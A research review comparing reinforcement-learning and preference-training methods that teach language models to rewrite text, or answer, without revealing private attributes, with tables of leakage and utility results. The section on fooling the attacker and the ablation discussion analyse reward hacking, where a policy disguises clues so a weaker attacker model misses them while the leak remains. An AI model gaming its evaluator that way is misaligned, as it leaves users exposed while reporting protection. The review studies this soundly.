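Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh retrained the model with parts of the reward removed. The table shows the share of attributes that GLM-5 inferred correctly, where lower is better, and the utility of the rewrites. The results for each trained version come from whichever of its first three rounds best balanced the two.

| Version | Inferred, main set | Utility, main set | Inferred, hard set | Utility, hard set |
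|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited text | 62.0% | 1.000 | 78.1% | 1.000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.8% | 0.905 | 56.4% | 0.917 |
| Full reward | 23.4% | 0.730 | 37.7% | 0.773 |
| No confidence term | 62.6% | 0.992 | 77.3% | 0.996 |
| Penalty for correct guesses only | 25.2% | 0.753 | 43.0% | 0.835 |
| No utility floor | 27.2% | 0.815 | 31.3% | 0.677 |

Without the confidence term, GLM-5 inferred 62.6 per cent of attributes on the main set and 77.3 per cent on the hard set, almost exactly what it could infer from the unedited text.

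Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh explain that when the reward only counts exposed attributes, rewrites in a group often tie, which leaves GRPO with no difference to learn from. But ties alone do not explain why the policy ended up far worse than its starting point of 38.8 and 56.4 per cent, since a policy that learned nothing would have stayed near those figures.

The policy probably learned from the utility term to edit as little as possible, as in the last column of the rent example. When every rewrite in a group exposes the same number of attributes, their rewards differ only in utility. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so the utility term's weight of 0.1 doesn't keep its effect small. Utility scores above 0.99 fit this explanation.

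### Fooling the attacker instead of removing the clue

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh argue that penalising a rewrite only when the attacker guesses correctly invites a different kind of reward hacking. Suppose a comment mentions a custom found in only one city. The policy could reword the mention so that the small attacker names the wrong city, while a stronger model, or anyone who lives there, still recognises the right one. The rewrite would earn the full privacy reward with the private detail still in place. If the reward penalises every confident guess, right or wrong, the policy gains nothing by misleading the attacker and has to remove the clue.

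As evidence, they point to the hard set, where GLM-5 inferred 43.0 per cent of attributes after training with the narrower penalty and 37.7 per cent after training with the full reward. But these figures come from different rounds, the second for the narrower penalty and the third for the full reward. Under both penalties, each further round removes more information. The appendix gives the results for each round:

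| Test set and penalty | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, any confident guess | 37.8% | 28.1% | 23.4% |
| Main, correct guesses only | 38.3% | 30.1% | 25.2% |
| Hard, any confident guess | 51.9% | 43.6% | 37.7% |
| Hard, correct guesses only | 52.1% | 43.0% | 39.5% |

At the same round, the two penalties never differ by more than two percentage points, and in one case the difference favours the narrower penalty. Even these small differences may be noise. In the paper's main results, GLM-5 inferred 31.9 per cent of attributes after the full model's first round on the main set, compared with 37.8 per cent here. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy of almost six points, which is larger than any difference between the two penalties.

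The argument is still sound in principle, because training rewards the policy for leaks that the attacker misses, just as best-of-N selection favours leaks that a detector misses. But the experiment gives little evidence that the policy learns to produce such leaks. A better test would give the same rewrites to the small attacker and to GLM-5. If the policy had learned to disguise clues, the small attacker's accuracy would fall much further than GLM-5's. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh do not report the small attacker's accuracy.

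Penalising wrong guesses also makes the text less useful. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, studied anonymisers that rewrite a text in response to an attacker's guesses, without further training. When a small model served as both attacker and anonymiser, it removed harmless content and turned an expressive story into a bland summary. They blame "ghost leaks", guesses that are invented or too vague to matter, and report a similar loss of utility in SEAL. Telling the attacker to answer "unknown" when unsure did not solve the problem.

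Their remedy is an arbitrator, a step in which the model checks each guess against the text and discards the unsupported ones before any editing. A reward could include the same check, which would protect harmless details that the attacker had misread but might not catch disguised clues. If the arbitrator were no more capable than the attacker, it could dismiss a wrong guess as unsupported and miss the clue that prompted it. Training with a stronger attacker would address both the misreadings and the missed clues more directly, but it would cost more.

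### The utility floor

Removing all the content from a text would protect its author perfectly. To prevent this, the utility floor assigns a reward of −1 to any rewrite with a utility score below 0.55, however private it is.

When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh removed the floor, the model hid more at every matched round but lost meaning quickly. Between the first and third rounds, utility fell from 0.815 to 0.650 on the main set and from 0.832 to 0.677 on the hard set. With the floor, utility after three rounds was 0.730 on the main set and 0.773 on the hard set. After a single round, however, the version without the floor had the better balance of privacy and utility on both sets, so the floor helps mainly when the model rewrites its own output several times.

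The utility floor is also a weaker guarantee than it appears, because utility is an average of three scores. A fluent sentence that adds nothing new would get 0.67 even if none of the original meaning survived. Above the floor, the reward gives the policy little reason to preserve meaning. Losing all of it lowers the reward by 0.033, while concealing one more of eight attributes raises it by 0.079 if the attacker's average confidence in the rest stays the same.

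The results show this imbalance. In the trained model's most private round on the main set, GLM-5 scored the model's rewrites 0.98 for readability but only 0.42 for preserved meaning. The comment about rent became "It can be expensive to find a place to live," which reads naturally and hides the author's income but is no longer about the author. For some texts, no reward could prevent this loss of meaning, because the private fact is what the person wanted to say.

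Duan and colleagues suggest measuring how much utility each further gain in privacy costs:

$$\text{cost in round } t = \frac{\text{utility lost in round } t}{\text{fall in the attacker's accuracy in round } t}$$

In GRASP's main results, the trade-off (lower is better) is 0.35 for the first round, 1.4 for the second, about 12 for the third and 0.7 for the fourth. The drop in the fourth round shows that the individual figures are noisy, but the first round clearly has the best trade-off. Stopping when the trade-off gets too poor therefore makes more sense than using a fixed number of rounds.

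### Reinforcement learning compared with DPO

SEAL and GRASP start from the same kind of fine-tuned model, so comparing them shows fairly directly what reinforcement learning adds. Both papers summarise the trade-off as the proportion of successful inferences removed minus the proportion of utility lost:

$$\text{overall score} = \frac{a_0 - a}{a_0} - (1 - u)$$

Here $a_0$ and $a$ are the attacker's accuracy before and after rewriting, and $u$ is utility. GRASP scored 0.396 on the main set and 0.294 on the hard set, while SEAL scored 0.368 and 0.266. The components were:

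| Test set and round | Inferred, SEAL | Utility, SEAL | Inferred, GRASP | Utility, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, best overall score | 26.2% | 0.791 | 26.0% | 0.815 |
| Main, most private | 24.4% | 0.698 | 19.5% | 0.683 |
| Hard, best overall score | 42.0% | 0.804 | 37.9% | 0.780 |
| Hard, most private | 36.9% | 0.727 | 33.2% | 0.706 |

At the best overall round on the main set, GRASP and SEAL were equally private, but GRASP preserved more utility. On the hard set, GRASP's advantage came from privacy. GRASP could also make text more private than SEAL could if the user accepted a greater loss of meaning. Two other judges, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, also scored GRASP higher overall on both sets, so the result doesn't depend on GLM-5 alone.

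The improvement is modest, and some of it may come from a change of goal, not only from the model learning from its own rewrites. SEAL's preferred versions had to be at least as useful as the rejected ones, whereas GRASP's reward gives privacy nine times the weight of utility.

GRASP was also worse than SEAL at hiding income and place of birth on the main set. GLM-5 inferred place of birth in 50 per cent of cases after GRASP's rewriting, 7 per cent after SEAL's and 32 per cent for the unedited text. Rewriting seems unlikely to have made birthplaces easier to guess. GRASP's figures for this attribute are all multiples of one eighth, but the figure for the unedited text is not, so GLM-5 may have scored GRASP on fewer comments. If so, the comparison on the main set is less reliable than the one on the hard set.

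Larger models without special training remain competitive with GRASP. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.301 and 0.299 when researchers had them rewrite texts in response to an attacker's guesses. They hid less identifying detail than GRASP but preserved more of the text. Using them requires sending the private text to another company, whereas GRASP runs on the user's own machine.

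### What two other rewards can detect

Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentStealth*, also used a fine-tuned model as its own attacker, but with a simpler reward. For a text with private attribute $a$ and an attacker's guess $\hat{a}$, it is

$$R = 0.5\,\big(1 - \mathbb{1}[\hat{a} = a]\big) + 0.5\,U$$

where $U$ measures similarity to the original text, largely through shared words and phrases. This reward can detect only whether the guess is right. It doesn't distinguish a clue that the policy has removed from one that it has disguised, which is the weakness Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh warn about. The test has the same blind spot, because it too counts any wrong guess as a success.

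Training raised the share of attributes that the attacker got wrong to 63.7 per cent, from 56.7 per cent when the same base model followed an attacker's feedback untrained. Most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning, which alone reached 62.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning added about one point on a test of 200 texts, which could easily be chance. The AgentStealth reward also lacks a confidence term, but privacy did not collapse as it did in the GRASP experiment, so omitting the term does not always cause a collapse.

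Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting*, used no attacker in their reward. One of its five parts is a penalty for names of people, places, organisations and products that appear in both the original text $x$ and the rewrite $y$:

$$r_{\text{entity}}(y) = -\frac{|E(x) \cap E(y)|}{|E(x)| + \epsilon}$$

Here $E$ is the set of names that a tagger finds, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The other parts cover meaning, length, format and writing style. The entity penalty can detect a copied name but not a clue without a name, such as the comment about rent.

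It also treats replacing a name the same as removing it. In one of the paper's examples, a review of a neighbourhood bar, the policy swapped the name of the district for a different one. This protects the reviewer but makes the review false. The policy also described the bar only as a "concealed residential gathering spot".

In Yelp reviews, 8.1 per cent of names survived rewriting, compared with 20.6 per cent for the best of three other methods. The reward penalises nearly the same quantity, so a low figure was to be expected. A more informative test used a classifier to identify which of ten people had written each review. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, was 0.51 for these rewrites and 0.66 for the next best method. Guessing would score about 0.1, so the rewrites still contained a good deal of information that could identify their authors.

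### From rewriting a text to answering a user

These rewriters have a much easier task than an assistant. GRASP receives a text, an instruction to anonymise it and a fixed list of attributes, so it never has to detect that a conversation has become sensitive. An assistant does, because most of the requests it receives don't raise privacy issues and the ones that do aren't labelled.

One result suggests that finding the clues is not the main difficulty once a model knows to look for them. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained a version of GRASP without feedback on which attributes were still exposed. At matched rounds, this version hid more than the full model in five of six comparisons, though it always preserved less utility. But it was still instructed to anonymise, so the result does not show that it would recognise the same clues while answering an ordinary question.

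The usefulness of a rewritten text can also be judged against the original. An assistant's answer has no original to compare it with, and a good answer may need to contain the private fact. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, studied a task between rewriting and answering. A small model on the user's device rewrites each question before sending it to a more capable model online, and has to determine which details the online model needs to answer well. A peanut allergy matters if the user wants snacks for a hike, but not if they want a program to rename files.

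The reward is −1 if the rewritten question contains any sensitive detail that the task doesn't need. Otherwise it rises with the share of needed details kept, and falls if the question is too long. With the full reward, 8.0 per cent of rewrites of general questions leaked an unneeded detail. Without the privacy part, the policy mostly copied the question and the figure rose to 49.7 per cent. Without the part for needed details, the policy wrote almost nothing, and on medical questions it kept only 29.9 per cent of the needed details, compared with 71.0 per cent under the full reward.

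The reward works only because language models had already labelled which details each question needed. Like the keyword reward for assistants, it compares an answer with a prepared list, although it can recognise close paraphrases. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker against facts that a reader could infer. When they used GPT-4o mini to look for leaks of every kind, including inferences and combinations of clues, it found at least one in 68.4 per cent of the rewrites. GPT-4o mini may have counted some details that the task needed, so the gap between 8.0 and 68.4 per cent may overstate what the reward misses. The gap still shows how much the result depends on the definition of a leak.

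A simulated attacker could help train an assistant not to reveal facts that readers can infer, such as the tenant's surgery in the earlier message about stairs and stitches. But it would also detect the surgery in her email to the physiotherapist, where mentioning it is appropriate. GRASP's reward would penalise both messages, so training an assistant with it would also require some way to account for what each recipient is entitled to know.

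## Adding privacy comparisons to preference data

A comparison teaches a model about disclosure only if its two answers differ in what they disclose. An obvious remedy is to write such pairs and mix them into ordinary preference data. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, did this with DPO, left its loss unchanged, and called the method Privacy-Pressure Preference Mixing (P3M). In each added pair, the preferred answer withholds an invented identifier and the rejected answer reveals it.

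Every training pool contained the same 500 helpfulness and 500 harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF, plus 0, 269, 538 or 1,076 privacy pairs. The set of 538 covers 100 identifiers, of which 33 appear once, 33 five times and 34 ten times. The set of 269 is half of this one, and the set of 1,076 includes it twice. Yang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 270M with five random seeds and a compressed Gemma 2 2B with three, for 100 steps per run.

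They do not give a batch size, but their membership test counts at most 100 distinct comparisons as used in any run, which suggests one comparison per step. If so, a baseline run used about 50 helpfulness and 50 harmlessness pairs, while a run with the most privacy data used about 24 of each. The privacy pairs therefore displaced ordinary pairs in training, even though the pools still contained all 1,000 ordinary pairs.

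| Privacy pairs | Canary score, 270M | Canary score, 2B | Helpfulness, 270M | Helpfulness, 2B | Harmlessness, 270M | Harmlessness, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.95 | −7.35 | 0.579 | 0.611 | 0.461 | 0.444 |
| 269 | −9.49 | −11.76 | 0.580 | 0.616 | 0.441 | 0.431 |
| 538 | −9.71 | −12.62 | 0.580 | 0.609 | 0.436 | 0.431 |
| 1,076 | −10.64 | −31.91 | 0.588 | 0.598 | 0.427 | 0.489 |

The canary score is the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to the hidden end of an identifier after a prompt containing its beginning. The other columns show the share of 150 held-out comparisons in which the model assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer, after adjusting for length.

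Helpfulness hardly changed. Harmlessness in the small model fell by 0.034, or about five comparisons out of 150, perhaps because each run used fewer harmlessness pairs. The larger model showed no steady trend, and its final figure of 0.489 varied widely between seeds.

All the harmlessness figures are below 0.5, so the models usually gave the rejected answer a higher probability. This can happen even when training works, because DPO raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the starting model, which can still leave the rejected answer more likely overall. Yang and colleagues give no accuracy for the untrained models, so it is unclear whether training improved or worsened harmlessness.

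### A secret the baseline never learned

In a canary test, researchers normally plant an invented string in the training data and then check whether the model has memorised it. The P3M baseline was not trained on the identifiers, so it had no leak for the privacy pairs to prevent, and its canary scores show only the probability it assigns to an unfamiliar string. A score of −7.95 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 2,800 per token. If the hidden part were four tokens long, the model would complete it roughly once in 65 trillion attempts.

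The other models were trained on pairs in which the rejected answers used strings from the same set of 100 as the test. DPO's loss keeps falling as the rejected answer becomes less likely, however unlikely it already is. Choosing at random from Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give a score of about −12.5, so the 2B model's score of −31.9 means it was actively avoiding these strings. The loss rewards this avoidance, and a low score on these strings doesn't show that the model would withhold a phone number it had memorised.

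### Telling which comparisons a model trained on

Yang and colleagues also tested membership inference, an attack that tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It reveals no new text, but it could confirm that a developer had used somebody's conversation. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a version for preference data. The attacker already has a comparison, and can query both the trained model and a reference model, such as the one from which training started. Yang and colleagues' variant gives each comparison the score

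$$s = \big[\bar\ell_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \bar\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)\big] - \big[\bar\ell_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \bar\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. A high score means that training moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, as DPO does on the pairs it uses. The AUROC is the probability that a random comparison from the training data outscores a random one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

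For Mistral-7B trained on programming answers, Feng and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after PPO. On film reviews, an easier task, AUROC was 0.56 after DPO and 0.51 after PPO. Under PPO, the comparisons reach the policy only through the reward model's scores. This fits the earlier finding that code in reward-model data rarely reappeared.

In the P3M experiment, the AUROC for the 2B model fell from 0.804 to about 0.6 once the data included privacy pairs. The results for each kind of comparison look quite different:

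| Privacy pairs | All comparisons | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.795 | – |
| 269 | 0.608 | 0.659 | 0.681 | 0.469 |
| 538 | 0.629 | 0.767 | 0.737 | 0.539 |
| 1,076 | 0.596 | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.493 |

With 1,076 privacy pairs, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were as easy to identify as in the baseline. Mixing the sources is enough to explain the low overall figure. Suppose that privacy pairs make up half of the comparisons on each side of the test, and that training has raised their scores above all the others, whether or not the run used them. A quarter of the match-ups are then between ordinary comparisons, where the AUROC is about 0.81, and a quarter are between privacy pairs, where it is about 0.49. The remaining half pit a privacy pair against an ordinary one, and the privacy pair always wins, so the training example wins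 half the time. Overall,

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \tfrac14(0.81) + \tfrac14(0.49) + \tfrac12(0.5) = 0.575$$

which is close to the reported 0.596. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the mix may account for part of the fall. The lower figures with 269 privacy pairs could reflect some real protection, but the groups are small (17 to 55 training examples each) and the effect disappears as the privacy data increases.

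The near-chance results for privacy pairs suggest that training affected the pairs a run never used about as much as the ones it did use, so the models may have learned to reject anything in this format instead of particular strings. Yang and colleagues could check this by splitting each run's canary scores by whether the run had used the identifier. At one comparison per step, even the runs with the most privacy data would have used fewer than half of the 100 identifiers.

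Their attack also compares different examples in each run. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) has a cleaner design, with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 held-out ones. Training on synthetic comparisons generated under differential privacy made the attack perform close to random guessing. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) protects only which of two answers an annotator preferred. Neither method is meant to teach a model to withhold personal data.

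### What a held-out test would need

A fair test of P3M would first train every model on records of invented people, so that each model has something to disclose. The researchers would then run DPO with and without privacy pairs, which would use different people and different kinds of detail. Finally, they would ask for the planted records in ordinary wording and count how many sampled answers disclosed them. The privacy pairs should replace ordinary pairs to keep the amount of data constant, as Yang and colleagues suggest for future work.

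The test should also include requests that deserve an answer, such as one for a restaurant's phone number. In every privacy pair in P3M, the preferred response withholds information, so a model that withheld everything would fit these pairs perfectly.

Real requests are also difficult because people disagree about what is acceptable. In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 169 people to judge disclosures in 60 situations from PrivacyLens, all involving sharing that violates a privacy norm. Each situation came in nine versions, which varied in detail and in how easily the person could be identified. Participants still accepted half of the disclosures overall, ranging from 74 per cent of the vaguest anonymous versions to 29 per cent of the most detailed versions that identified the person directly. Even when given six sets of a person's earlier judgements, GPT-5.4 predicted that person's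 decisions correctly only 72 per cent of the time. A test with one fixed label per request would therefore count many people's real preferences as mistakes.

### Privacy labels in general safety data

Some public datasets already contain the necessary labels. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, describes how annotators labelled the more than 300,000 items in *BeaverTails* (2023). They checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, including privacy, and then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) also lists a privacy category in a related dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

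A developer could select the comparisons in which only one answer has the privacy label, and use the harmlessness ranking so that an answer that leaks private information isn't preferred for being more helpful. A limited search found no reward model trained and tested on such a subset.

General preference data may contain few privacy comparisons to select. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) scanned its preference data for personal information, and over 93 per cent of the flagged samples contained indirect identifiers, such as ages or fictional usernames. The paper also tested its reward models on pairs with personal details removed or replaced with placeholders, and they still ranked nearly all the pairs correctly. It suggests that the models therefore don't rely on personal data. But a reward model that ignored personal data altogether would also pass this test, and it would not penalise a leak.

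### Preference pairs built for privacy

*PrivacyMind* (2023) used an early form of paired training. It trained the model to write both a desired answer, with placeholders for names, and an undesired answer, with the names left in. Because the model imitates both answers, it also learns to produce the leaking one, and protection depends on the model distinguishing between the two labels.

Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, used DPO instead, with pairs built from PrivacyLens tasks. They scored answers by the share of sensitive items leaked, $L$, and by helpfulness, $H$, both between 0 and 1. An answer that leaks nothing earns

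$$R_{\text{clean}} = b_2 + (1-b_2)H^{\beta}$$

and an answer that leaks anything earns

$$R_{\text{leak}} = -\min\big(1,\; b_1 + L^{\alpha} + H^{\beta}\big)$$

with $\alpha < 1$, $\beta > 1$ and two adjustable offsets, $b_1$ and $b_2$. Under Lan and colleagues' keyword reward, a complete answer with one leak could beat a clean answer with an omission. Here any leak makes the score negative, and being more helpful makes a leaking answer score lower still, down to a limit of −1.

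Cheng and colleagues' headline result is a 12.32-point reduction in leakage on Mistral-7B, from 23.7 to 11.4 per cent. The 23.7 per cent is for a rival system that checks for private information before answering, not for the untrained model. Compared with untrained models, leakage fell from 8.8 to 4.2 per cent in one arrangement of several cooperating agents. Even then, at least one of ten sampled answers leaked in 27 per cent of cases.

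The claim that training also helped every model on the ConfAIde benchmark doesn't fit the published scores. On the test of whether a model keeps a secret in a free response, Mistral's score fell from 95.4 to 80.0 or 83.7, depending on which agent's training it received, while Qwen's rose slightly from 72.0, so the two models can't both have improved.

PrivAct's labels also come from language models, and they are based on PrivacyLens's lists of sensitive information. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out in *PrivacyAlign* that these lists often include exactly what the user asked to share. In one task, a user wants to send a fertility clinic the details it needs, and the list marks her available dates and her questions for the doctor as sensitive.

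Tamber and colleagues collected human judgements instead, and theirs is the strongest result from the search. They generated 1,350 scenarios in which an assistant with access to private material must send a message or post. For each scenario, people marked whether each of two candidate messages leaked something sensitive or omitted something needed, and chose the better message. The dataset contains 3,516 annotations from 599 people.

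Three small language models were trained on 1,150 of the scenarios as reward models that compare two answers, then tested on the other 200. Training raised their accuracy at predicting the human preference from 43–52 per cent to 77–83 per cent, and at labelling leaks from 44–49 per cent to 77–82 per cent. Judging by the training labels, always answering "leak" would have been right about 58 per cent of the time. The gain is therefore substantial, and is the clearest evidence that a reward model can learn to recognise leaks from suitable comparisons.

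The reward model appears to need training. When Tamber and colleagues used an untrained model as the reward, the policy ended up worse than it started, though they give no figures. *MosaicLeaks* (2026), which studies research assistants that may reveal private information through their web searches, found a similar weakness in an untrained Qwen3-4B. The model caught every leak, but only 29.3 per cent of the cases it flagged were leaks. Training on labelled examples gave better results.

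Accurate leak labels did not guarantee a good policy. Tamber and colleagues compared three rewards in reinforcement learning: Lan and colleagues' keyword rule with its own data, the trained reward model, and an untrained judge given the human annotations for each training prompt.

| Reward | Nemotron 4B: leaked | Omitted | Neither | Qwen3-8B: leaked | Omitted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
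| No further training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Keyword rule | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| Trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
| Judge with annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |

The trained reward model halved Nemotron's leakage, but both policies left out more of the information the task needed. Tamber and colleagues had excluded the omission labels from the reward model's training because the labels were too sparse, so it had learned much more about leaks than about missing information. For Qwen3-8B, the simple keyword rule worked better than the reward model.

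The judge with annotations produced the most answers with neither fault, though still less than a third of the total. It is expensive to extend because every training prompt needs human annotations. On PrivacyLens, which was not used in training, policies trained with this judge were more helpful and leaked less. Nemotron's leakage fell from 49.3 to 38.3 per cent, but the two Qwen models improved by only about two points each. Tamber and colleagues report no results on outside benchmarks for policies trained with the reward model.
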